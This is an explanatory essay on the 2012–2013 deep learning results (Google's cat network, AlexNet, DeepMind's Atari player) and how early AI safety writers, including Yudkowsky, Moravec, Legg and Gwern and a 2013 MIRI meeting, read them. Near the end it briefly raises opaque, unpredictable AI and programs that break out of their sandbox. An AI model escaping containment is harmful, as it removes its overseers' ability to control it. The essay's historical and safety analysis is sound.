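# The deep learning results of 2012–2013 and how the early AI safety community read them

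## Four announcements, June 2012 to December 2013

Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units. Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have many layers of units between input and output. Between June 2012 and December 2013, three research results showed that large networks of this kind could learn to recognise objects in photographs and play video games. In the same period, Google hired Ray Kurzweil, an inventor best known for forecasting when machines would match people.

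Few people worried about dangerous AI at the time, and most of them gathered around the discussion forum LessWrong, the Singularity Institute in Berkeley (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in early 2013) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). None of the four announcements came from this group, and how much the news should have changed their views depends on details that are easy to miss behind the headline numbers.

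### How a neural network learns

A unit takes numbers from the units below it, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With this function, if three units below send 2, 1 and 3, and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the sum is 1 − 1 + 0.6, so the unit's output is 0.6. The bottom layer receives raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the top layer gives an answer, such as a probability for every possible label.

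Training changes the weights. Suppose the right output in this example was 1. The squared error is then (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and calculus shows whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it. A small step in those directions changes the weights to 0.516, −0.992 and 0.224, and the output rises to 0.712. The weight on the largest input changes most because it had the most influence on the error. In a network with many layers, the same calculation runs backwards from the output, so the weights in earlier layers are corrected too. The programmer repeats this over a great many examples, a small batch at a time, without ever specifying what a cat looks like.

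### Learning to see, with and without labels

Most machine learning in 2012 relied on labelled data. To build a program that could tell cars from motorcycles, researchers first had to collect tens of thousands of pictures and label each one. Dean and Ng (2012) announced on 26 June, in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, that Google researchers had trained a network on unlabelled still frames from YouTube. One unit in the network came to respond strongly to pictures of cats.

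In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections on one frame from each of ten million videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The scale was unusual for the time, when other large networks in the literature had around ten million connections.

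With no labels, the training needs some other error to reduce. The Google network was an autoencoder, a network whose task is to encode an image as a set of features and then rebuild the image from them. For each image $x$, training lowered the quantity

$$\lVert W_2 W_1^T x - x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j \sqrt{\epsilon + H_j (W_1^T x)^2}$$

Here $W_1$ holds the encoding weights and $W_2$ the decoding weights, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activity. The network pools its features into groups (the $H_j$), and the square root makes the penalty smaller when activity falls within one group than when it spreads over several. With the small constant $\epsilon$ ignored and every feature weighted equally, two features with activity 3 and 4 add a penalty of √(9 + 16) = 5 if they are in the same group and 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in separate ones. Features that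 tend to be active together therefore end up in the same group, and the group's output stays fairly steady when an eye or an ear shifts by a few pixels.

Le and colleagues stacked three such stages, each working on the output of the one below. The bottom stage can pick up only small local patterns, and the higher stages pick up recurring arrangements of those patterns. Cats and human faces are common on YouTube and their parts keep the same layout, so a unit that represents the whole layout is presumably an efficient way to encode many frames. This is roughly how a network can develop a cat detector without being trained to detect cats. The researchers used the label "cat" only after training, when they ran labelled test pictures through the network and looked for the unit that best separated cats from everything else.

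Le and colleagues did this first for human faces, with 37,000 test images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, against 64.8% for a program that always answers "no face". They chose both the unit and its threshold, the best of twenty, using the test images, which inflates the score a little. It can't inflate it by much, since picking the best unit in the same network before training gave only 67.0%. When they removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which is good evidence that the unit had learned from faces. The cat unit was right 74.8% of the time, against the same 64.8% for always answering no.

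The most widely repeated figure was a 70% relative improvement on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs sorted by human labellers into some 22,000 categories. Accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, so the network still got about 84 pictures in 100 wrong, though random guessing would score below 0.005%. Dean and Ng attributed the gain to unlabelled data. In the technical paper's control experiment, however, the same network trained on the labelled pictures alone reached 13.6%, so two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the YouTube stills. On an older ImageNet version with about 10,000 categories, the network needed the unlabelled training stage to beat the previous best of 16.7%. It scored 16.1% without that stage and 19.2% with it.

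AlexNet, the result of autumn 2012, used no unlabelled data. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and entered it in ImageNet's annual contest under the team name SuperVision; the name AlexNet came later. The contest used 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million labelled pictures for training and 150,000 for testing. It measured top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matched the correct label.

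*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes AlexNet as having eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere else, and the layer needs far fewer weights than one in which every unit has its own. The units in Google's network each had their own weights, which partly explains why it had a billion connections while AlexNet had 60 million weights. In AlexNet's last three layers, every unit connected to every unit in the layer below, and the final layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 labels.

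A network with sixty million weights can memorise much of a set of 1.2 million pictures without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The Toronto team tried to prevent this in two main ways. They trained on random crops and mirror images, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the resulting examples were highly similar. They also used dropout, a new technique that switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on a particular other unit being present. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were consumer gaming hardware.

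The published error rate of 15.3% comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues also report 16.4% for the average of five networks and 18.2% for a single AlexNet, which is still eight points better than the runner-up's 26.2%. The fairest comparison is probably 16.4% against 26.2%, because both entries combined several classifiers and the five networks used only the data that the contest supplied. The gap was odd because the best entries from the next three teams were so close together, between 26.2% and 27.1% (ImageNet 2012). All three refined the same approach, in which researchers design the visual features by hand and a program learns only how to weigh them.

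Google's 15.8% is an accuracy, with one guess among 22,000 categories, while Toronto's 15.3% is an error rate, with five guesses among 1,000. However, both groups also reported results on an older version of ImageNet with some 10,000 categories, though their test splits differed slightly. A version of AlexNet with one extra layer got 32.6% of those pictures right on the first guess, and Google's network got 19.2%. So the smaller network, trained only on labeled pictures and on two graphics cards, did much better than the one that had used a thousand machines.

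Krizhevsky and colleagues still expected unsupervised training, which uses no labels, to help, and wrote that they had left it out to keep the experiments simple. They had fewer doubts about size. Removing one of the middle layers lowered first-guess accuracy by about two percentage points, and they wrote that all their experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

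### Kurzweil goes to Google

The December 2012 announcement was about a hire. The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) reported that Kurzweil would start on 17 December as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing. He had standing in the area because he had built early systems for reading printed text aloud. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, praised his "ambitious, long-term thinking" in a statement published in Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google*.

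Outside engineering, Kurzweil was known for predicting that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that one would. In that test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out his reasoning for the date. He argued that brain-scanning tools were doubling in resolution every year, that models of the brain would follow the scans, and that computing hardware would be powerful enough to run them by the end of the 2020s.

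That argument did not depend on a network learning to label photographs, and Kurzweil had made the bet ten years before AlexNet. His arrival at Google came with no system, experiment or measurement, so it was very weak evidence about what machines could do. It was better evidence about what Google wanted to spend money on, and perhaps about how respectable long-range talk of machine intelligence had become inside a large company. A commenter on LessWrong's link post, *Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on AI*, wondered whether Kurzweil had any ideas that would advance the field.

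### From seeing to acting

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 19 December 2013) described a network that chose actions, whereas the networks of 2012 had labelled pictures. The paper came from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following month. DeepMind applied the network to seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from rewards it receives after acting. Here the reward was the change in the game's score.

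The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and converted to greyscale. Nobody gave it the rules or the positions of the ball or the enemies. It output one number for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions the game allowed. Each number estimated Q, the total future reward from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one so that it kept trying other actions.

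The difficulty is that no one can supply the correct Q values to train on. Q-learning, a method that long predates deep learning, gets round this with an identity that the true values have to satisfy:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The value of action $a$ in situation $s$ equals the immediate reward $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next situation $s'$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When the current estimates don't satisfy this equation, the program adjusts them slightly to reduce the mismatch.

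In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and, on some screen, the network's estimate for "left" is 2.0. The player moves left, the ball knocks out a brick, and the reward is 1. On the next screen the network's highest estimate is 3.0. The target for the earlier estimate is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so 2.0 was too low by 1.7. If the program kept its estimates in a plain table and corrected a tenth of each error, the entry would rise from 2.0 to 2.17. This also affects the screen before, where no brick fell. If "left" is the best move on the screen that follows, the target there is 0 + 0.9 × 2.17, or about 1.95, slightly more than it would have been before the correction. Over many repetitions, the reward for hitting the brick raises the estimates for the moves that set it up.

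DeepMind's program had no table, because there are far too many possible screens. It adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared error, in this case 1.7² = 2.89, by the same procedure as in the photograph networks. Adjusting the weights for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens. This is why a network is attractive, but it had also caused problems. Theorists had shown in the 1990s that Q-learning with this kind of function could diverge, and most of the field had retreated to simpler functions.

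Mnih and colleagues used experience replay to keep training stable. The program stored its latest million frames of play, each with the action taken, the reward and the screen that followed, and trained on small random samples of them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a player that currently favours moving left sees mostly the left of the screen and so learns mostly about the left. Random samples from a long stretch of play break this feedback loop. Training never diverged in their experiments, though they had no proof that it wouldn't.

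The table gives average scores, with the better of two earlier learning methods for comparison. The human figure is an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning method | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
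| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The network beat both of those methods on all seven games. But DeepMind claimed only six wins over earlier work, because a third method, which evolved a separate strategy for each game, had scored 1,720 on Space Invaders in its best single run. That method searched for one fixed sequence of moves that worked. DeepMind's network had to score well while making some moves at random, so its six wins are stronger than the scores alone suggest.

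The network beat the human expert at three games: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, reports human-level play at six, apparently confusing these wins with the six over other programs. The paper itself describes the Beam Rider result as "close to human performance", which is generous for a score 55% as high as the expert's. On Seaquest, the network scored 1,705 points to the expert's 28,010, or about 6%. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to those games' need for long-term strategy. Their training method may have added to the problem, since it counted every gain in score as 1, whatever its size, so the network could not learn that some targets were worth far more than others.

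DeepMind's program was new in how little had to change between games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, but with the same layers and the same learning procedure. The settings were also the same for every game except Space Invaders. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, which made the lasers in that game invisible because of the rate at which they blinked, so the researchers switched to every third frame.

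### How the field judged 2012

Machine learning researchers already thought deep learning had made an important advance before the Atari player appeared. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012) described their mood in the *New York Times* on 23 November 2012. Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of machine handwriting recognition, told Markoff that a jump in accuracy of this kind "is very rare indeed". LeCun was not neutral, having worked on neural networks for decades, but the article also cited results from other researchers. Hinton's students had won a contest run by the drug company Merck to predict which molecules might make useful medicines, even though they entered at the last minute, had no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets, and had less data than neural networks usually need. Richard Rashid of Microsoft reported 30% fewer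 errors in speech recognition, which he said was the largest change in accuracy since 1979, but added that the software still got one word in seven or eight wrong.

Oddly, the article doesn't mention AlexNet's win the month before. Its example from vision is Google's network, with its 15.8% accuracy, and it misreports the 16,000 processor cores as 16,000 computers. Markoff also reminded readers that some researchers in the 1960s had expected a workable artificial intelligence within ten years, and that a wave of AI companies had collapsed in the 1980s.

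The researchers he quoted talked about accuracy and speed, and none of them gave a date for human-level AI. Hinton came closest to a forecast when he said that the approach "scales beautifully" and that "you just need to keep making it bigger and faster". He had good grounds for saying this about recognising images and speech. The 2012 results gave no evidence on whether it was also true of planning over long stretches of time, where DeepMind's player fell short a year later.

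## Two views of neural networks among safety researchers

People who worried about dangerous AI had argued about neural networks for years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The best-known doubter was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, who wrote about neural networks in 2007 and 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson posted before LessWrong opened in 2009. Fewer people expected that, once computers became powerful enough, neural networks would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Two of them, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, had predicted when AGI would arrive.

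### What Yudkowsky wrote

Yudkowsky made at least three separate claims about neural networks in his posts, though later readers often treat them as a single verdict. He thought that people praised the networks for bad reasons, that nobody was entitled to expect AGI from a method they did not understand, and that nobody could make an AI safe without understanding how it worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first complaint was about how people praised neural networks. In *The "Outside the Box" Box* (October 2007), he wrote that everyone outside the field had the same idea for revolutionizing AI, which was to use neural networks because they work like the brain. He called this a cached thought, his term in *Cached Thoughts* for an answer that people retrieve from memory without working it out again. In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), he mocked the claim that neural networks are "decentralized,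 just like democracies".

In a post of 17 November 2008, Yudkowsky rejected a more serious argument for neural networks. According to this argument, logical AI, in which people write the rules and facts in by hand, has failed to produce intelligence, and neural networks are the opposite of logical AI, so neural networks will succeed. Yudkowsky answered that ten thousand failures don't tell anyone what will work, because there are far more than two ways to build an AI. He wrote that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, and that this fact alone supported no particular conclusion either. He also praised the standard training method for working well on many practical problems.

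Yudkowsky objected to comparing neural networks with brains in *Failure By Analogy* (2008). He wrote that a trained network resembles a brain about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and that if a loose likeness were enough, one might equally expect the abilities of an earthworm. Early inventors built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers could explain lift without mentioning birds. Yudkowsky then imagined someone who calculates that the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, buys a supercomputer of that speed and waits for intelligence to emerge. The buyer can't explain why that speed should be enough without pointing to a human being.

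It would be easy to conclude that Yudkowsky thought copying the brain blindly would never work. In fact he said that it would. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, his post of 7 December 2008 in the long exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding it:

- running the best neural network algorithms on a supercomputer as fast as the brain
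- waiting for the internet to become complex enough
- typing in a huge number of common-sense facts
- duplicating a human brain part by part from scans
- evolving an AI by simulated natural selection

He wrote that the last two would eventually work, given enough time and resources, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He didn't say this about the brain-sized neural network, but he didn't call it impossible either. He wrote that the general belief that one can build AI without understanding it "is not necessarily false", but claimed that people without insight into intelligence had no good grounds for hope.

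In the same post, Yudkowsky makes the safety claim in a conversation with a man who wants to build AI without understanding it. Even if that worked, he tells the man, "you wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it". He expanded on this in a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk. Decades of tweaking had made neural networks more powerful, he wrote, but they were opaque, and their inventors had not been thinking about Friendly AI, his term for a very capable AI whose goals reliably match human values. His nightmare was a field full of mature, powerful techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI but were useless for building a friendly one.

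### What AlexNet could refute

AlexNet's contest result in 2012 could not show that people had praised neural networks for good reasons in 2008. The comparison with democracies was a bad argument whether or not the networks worked. AlexNet did weaken the rhetorical part of the complaint, which described neural networks as a thirty-year-old idea that had made no progress.

The result could not refute the safety claim either, because accuracy on photographs is almost no evidence about whether people could predict the behaviour of a much more capable system. If anything, the success of an opaque method made the outcome Yudkowsky feared slightly more likely.

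Yudkowsky's claim about understanding was more vulnerable to the new evidence. AlexNet was nowhere near AGI, so it could not settle the matter, but it was evidence against his reason for the claim, that work without insight is slow and tedious and usually disappoints. AlexNet's learned features had clearly beaten those that rival teams designed using their knowledge of images. A doubter could fairly reply that labelling photographs was just the sort of narrow problem on which Yudkowsky had already said neural networks did well. AlexNet should therefore have moved Yudkowsky partway towards the believers.

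LessWrong had a good opportunity to discuss this at the time, because the site was reposting Yudkowsky's old essays in order. A user called MinibearRex reposted the November 2008 essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on 29 October 2012, about a month after AlexNet's win, and nobody commented. The repost of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* drew one reply, which challenged the essay's weak point: "You can build things you don't understand." The commenter added that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that people didn't understand and that beat other methods, but didn't mention AlexNet or Google's cat network.

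### The dispute over what he meant

In 2023, Yarrow Bouchard's LessWrong post *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?* asked how Yudkowsky, who had criticized neural networks in 2008, had come to warn that they might soon outsmart humanity. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural networks can work. His main objection had been that they were black boxes, too hard to make safe. Gwern wrote that Yudkowsky had been wrong about the timing, as had almost everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at the subject, including Gwern.

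Other commenters read the same posts as a prediction that AGI would need either a well-understood design or a detailed copy of the brain. One of them argued that someone who expected neural networks to succeed would be unlikely to write about them this way.

The 2008 text gives Gwern some support. When the man in the dialogue says that neural networks solve problems and nobody knows how, Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that they solve problems, but replies that not knowing how your AI works "is not good. It is bad." He was also less sceptical about learning than Hanson, who wrote in *Shared AI Wins* that getting human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Yudkowsky asked in reply whether a human baby gets raw data, and said he pictured an AI developing in much the same way, but starting with less built in.

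But he wanted the right things built in, including procedures for weighing evidence and reasoning about causes, and on this point the text favours the other reading. Under the November post, someone using the name Marvin Minsky argued that even networks with many layers could not learn to tell whether a figure was all in one piece. Yudkowsky said that this would not surprise him much, and added, "I'm no fan of neurons". The neural network he did admire in that post was a robot's controller that learned to run in about a minute. It had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and he stressed that the builders knew how it worked. He also told the man in the dialogue that it is hard to build a flying machine without "a concept of aerodynamic lift". That claim is about whether the machine can fly, not whether it is safe. A later commenter pointed out that the Montgolfier brothers'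 balloon flew even though they thought smoke lifted it.

Gwern is right that Yudkowsky never ruled out neural networks, but calling his mistake one of timing seems too generous. Yudkowsky expected understanding to come before success, so he was wrong about how success would come as well as when. One defender suggested that he might have seen the potential of neural networks and kept quiet for safety's sake. That is hard to reconcile with his repeated, scornful public writing about them.

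Later recollections suggest that Yudkowsky had doubted what neural networks could do, as well as whether anyone could make them safe, but they don't settle the question. Bouchard remembered a Facebook discussion from some time between 2014 and 2017 in which Yudkowsky accepted deep learning as evidence but still doubted that neural networks were the main route to AGI. In a 2023 podcast, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, had gone beyond what he expected from stacking more layers, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. However, he was talking about a kind of network that did not exist in 2008.

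### The case for neural networks, with dates

Gwern summed up the believers' argument as "humans are neural nets; therefore, neural nets must work for AGI", and called it obviously correct. Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) gives a fuller version, which contrasts two pictures of the brain. In one, evolution built many specialised modules, so an engineer would have to work out and rebuild each one. In the other, most of the brain is a general learner that acquires its abilities from experience. This makes AGI look much easier to build, because an engineer mainly needs a good learning method and enough computing power.

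Neither version of the argument provides a timeline. The existence of a brain proves that some network of neurons can be intelligent, but it doesn't prove that human engineers can find a comparable design soon. The believers looked to hardware to estimate dates.

The roboticist Moravec set out his forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much computing power would match the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best, and scaled that up to about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computer power until it reached that figure.

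The method tolerates fairly large errors because the trend is exponential. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a brain estimate that is ten times too low delays the date by only 1.5 × log₂10, or about five years. But the figure of 10<sup>17</sup> in Yudkowsky's parody is ten thousand times Moravec's, a difference that shifts the date by twenty years.

People still disagree about what date Moravec gave. Yudkowsky has said that Moravec predicted AGI around 2010. A commenter who checked the book objected that Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain's raw power in 2010, and that the relevant section is titled "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Another commenter attributed the gap between the two dates to Moravec's view that progress depends on the machines most researchers can afford, which are closer to personal computers than to supercomputers. In *The Scaling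 Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern read projections of this kind as implying insect-level prototypes in the 2010s and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s, and judged that the projections were holding up.

Gwern criticizes Moravec for expecting too much of robotics, leaning towards dates that were too early and playing down training. The last of these matters most for Moravec's method, because enough hardware to run a brain-sized network is not enough to train one. Suppose the network needs thirty years of experience, as an adult human has had, and its builders want to train it in one year. They need thirty times the computing power, which adds more than seven years at the same rate of doubling. The delay is longer if the network learns more slowly than a person from the same experience.

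Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published his forecasts on his blog. At the end of 2011, six months before Google announced its cat network, he left his estimate for human-level AGI unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. The mean was later because his distribution had a long right tail.

By Gwern's account, about half of Legg's confidence came from the hardware trend and half from excitement about the neuroscience of the mid-2000s. Legg seems to have thought that neuroscience was finally revealing how the brain's parts worked, so that DeepMind could build them one by one and join them as computers improved. Gwern described this as the company's approach even in 2020. Gwern later wrote that researchers had forgotten or abandoned most of that neuroscience, and that the leading networks looked nothing like a brain. The hardware half of Legg's reasoning has therefore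 held up much better than the neuroscience half. Yudkowsky was right that AI would not work because it closely resembled the brain, but the approach he was criticising succeeded without that resemblance.

### Why so few people saw it coming

Gwern had also been a doubter, and around 2004 thought that forecasts based on computing power seemed like numerology, since nobody had a general algorithm that improved when given more of it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern plainly admits having been wrong. Gwern's separate draft, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, tries to explain how so many people made the same mistake.

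With small computers and small datasets, a researcher can nearly always get a better score by building in knowledge of the problem, for example by designing an edge detector by hand. A general method has to learn this knowledge from data, so it does worse. Researchers and funders favor the methods that score best, and few people work on the general method. It continues to look useless, partly because hardly anyone is improving it. Trying it at a large scale might show its worth, but nobody will pay for a supercomputer to run experiments that will mostly fail. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". It ends when hardware becomes so cheap that a few enthusiasts can pay for the failed experiments themselves.

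AlexNet fits this view well, since the Toronto team trained it on two gaming graphics cards. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints a recollection by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that also fits. As a young man, Minsky had hoped that a big enough network might learn to imagine things, but he gave up after the 1950s because he could not afford a few million neurons.

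Gwern goes further and says that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s in any alternative history, because the field had plenty of ideas but lacked computing power. That is probably true of the 1970s but less clear for 2008. One LessWrong commenter guessed that researchers in 2008, given the recipe for a small modern language model, could have had it running within a year. The draft itself says that the right techniques would have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years earlier. On this view, researchers lacked the recipe, though finding it would have taken many failed experiments and a great deal of computing power to run them.

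The trap partly excuses the doubters. It explains why poor scores in 2008 were weak evidence against neural networks. A doubter could reasonably have said that nobody knew whether they would scale, but this reasoning did not justify scorn. The believers could not prove their case either, and anyone can claim that a method that doesn't work will work on a bigger computer.

Their rate of improvement could have distinguished neural networks from the hopeless methods. In an invented example, a hand-tuned method has a 30% error rate that falls by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in computing power, while a general method has a 60% error rate that falls by ten points. The general method catches up after a bit more than three tenfold increases, which takes about 17 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Someone who compared only current scores would back the wrong method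 throughout that period, but could have predicted the crossing by measuring both methods at two levels of computing power, provided that the trends held.

Gwern asks which graph a sensible person should have believed, and can't remember one for neural networks. But *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites language-processing papers from 2001 and 2007 as earlier cases in which curves like these crossed. The 2007 paper came from Google's translation group. In his November 2008 post, Yudkowsky described discussing Google's translation system with Peter Norvig, the company's research director. Someone had told Yudkowsky it was remarkable that a team with no Arabic speakers had built an Arabic translator from a mass of data. He thought this was no more significant than the fact that the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, played chess poorly. He wanted to know what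 kind of algorithm the translator used, and didn't ask how much it improved with more data.

A reader named Jed Harris commented on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that the research community had mostly grown out of the attitudes Yudkowsky was attacking, and that there was "a need to move on and look at current work". He recommended Andrew Ng, among others. Four years later, Ng was one of the two people who announced Google's cat network. Yudkowsky agreed that much of AI had moved far ahead, but said his complaint was about the people trying to build AGI, who he said still believed in mysterious algorithms.

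The trap therefore excuses the doubters for not expecting a breakthrough by 2012. It is a weaker excuse for not following the trends that might have warned them, and it does not excuse continued doubt after AlexNet, when the hard results had arrived.

At least one LessWrong commenter remembers changing their mind about neural networks in these years, for technical reasons. Writing about a decade later, the commenter guessed that this happened between 2010 and 2014. Researchers had worried that training would get stuck at a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though much better settings exist elsewhere. The commenter came to believe that this hardly matters in networks with more weights than they need to fit their data, and that ordinary training with a few simple tricks roughly approximates ideal reasoning from evidence. AlexNet, which had far more weights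 than training pictures, is a plausible cause of the change, but the guessed dates run from two years before it to two years after, so we can't tell whether it was.

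## The October 2013 argument at MIRI about learned systems

On 27 October 2013, a year after AlexNet's win and two months before DeepMind's Atari paper, five people met to argue about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser was its executive director. Holden Karnofsky, who had called the meeting, was co-chief executive of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The other two were at Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

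MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, edited and paraphrased for clarity, brevity and privacy, so its wording may not be exactly what anyone said. MIRI also published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky rewrote the statements of his own views, and all five approved the result.

### Had neural networks lost?

Neural networks came up during a discussion of whether AI researchers understand their own programs. Amodei suggested that Yudkowsky's complaints applied best to the early, naive work on neural networks. Yudkowsky recalled a time when people had liked the networks because nobody understood them. When Steinhardt said they were still around, Yudkowsky replied, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were "the hottest thing around".

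Yudkowsky then said that deep belief networks were different, and Steinhardt called them "new branding of neural networks". Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that researchers looked at the middle nodes of deep belief networks to see what categories the system was forming, and that people now liked to have "theoretical justifications and transparent internals". Steinhardt said "I agree", but it isn't clear how much of this he agreed with.

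A deep belief network is a neural network with many layers that learns a statistical model of its training data. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced the method in 2006. It trains one layer at a time, without labels. The program shows a picture to the bottom layer, and each hidden unit in the layer above switches on with a probability that depends on its weights. The program uses those hidden units to reconstruct the picture, and then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction. It changes the weight between pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$ by

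$$\Delta w_{ij} = \epsilon \left( \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}} \right)$$

Here $v_i$ and $h_j$ are 1 when the pixel and the unit are on and 0 when they are off, the angle brackets denote an average over many pictures, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a pixel and a unit are both on for 80% of real pictures but only 30% of reconstructions. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05, which makes them more likely to be on together. Once the first hidden layer is trained, its activity becomes the training data for the next one. Researchers often finished with ordinary gradient training on labelled examples.

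Yudkowsky was right that this method had more theory behind it, since its update rule comes approximately from a model of probability. But the theory describes how the weights change and doesn't explain what the finished weights do. Researchers can also look at the middle nodes of any neural network. Google's team found its cat unit that way in an autoencoder, but knowing which unit responded to cats did not tell them how the network recognised a cat.

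Individual nodes have also turned out to be a poor place to look for categories. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that each neuron in a modern language model contributes to several features, and that its contribution depends on the context. The paper is not about deep belief networks, but nothing in the 2006 training method obviously prevents the same mixing.

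The larger problem with Yudkowsky's distinction is that AlexNet was not a deep belief network. It learned by plain gradient descent on labelled pictures, the method whose mystique Yudkowsky thought had faded, and it had no layer-by-layer stage. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, notes from 2015, attributes most of the recent advances to learning from labelled data and describes researchers leaving other areas to work on it. The notes add that convolutional networks had existed for more than 20 years. This old kind of network succeeded mostly because it now had more data and computing power. Steinhardt's "new branding" was a little glib about the training method, but he understood the state of the field much better than Yudkowsky did. Oddly, nobody in the transcript mentions AlexNet, which would have been the obvious answer to Yudkowsky's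 question.

### Must safety be built in from the start?

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could turn a powerful system made "of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI afterwards. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee limits on the software's behaviour. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would offer no such guarantees.

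Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical work and persuasion. The more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development someone can add it. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but somebody has to persuade the developers to do it.

Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system into a Friendly AI if nobody could say exactly how it classified images. In Amodei's hypothetical example, Google builds a system about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical learning much like a neural network's, and sells it as a module that can help fly a plane or steer a robot.

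Yudkowsky said he was "basically happy" with the module, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module formed beliefs but made no decisions. He first asked whether it worked the way the brain does. He said most of the cortex may be doing roughly the same thing, so a copy of its method might learn far more than vision. He was also nervous about a module taken from a soup of evolving programs, some of which had broken out of their sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely). Amodei thought Google was unlikely to build anything like that.

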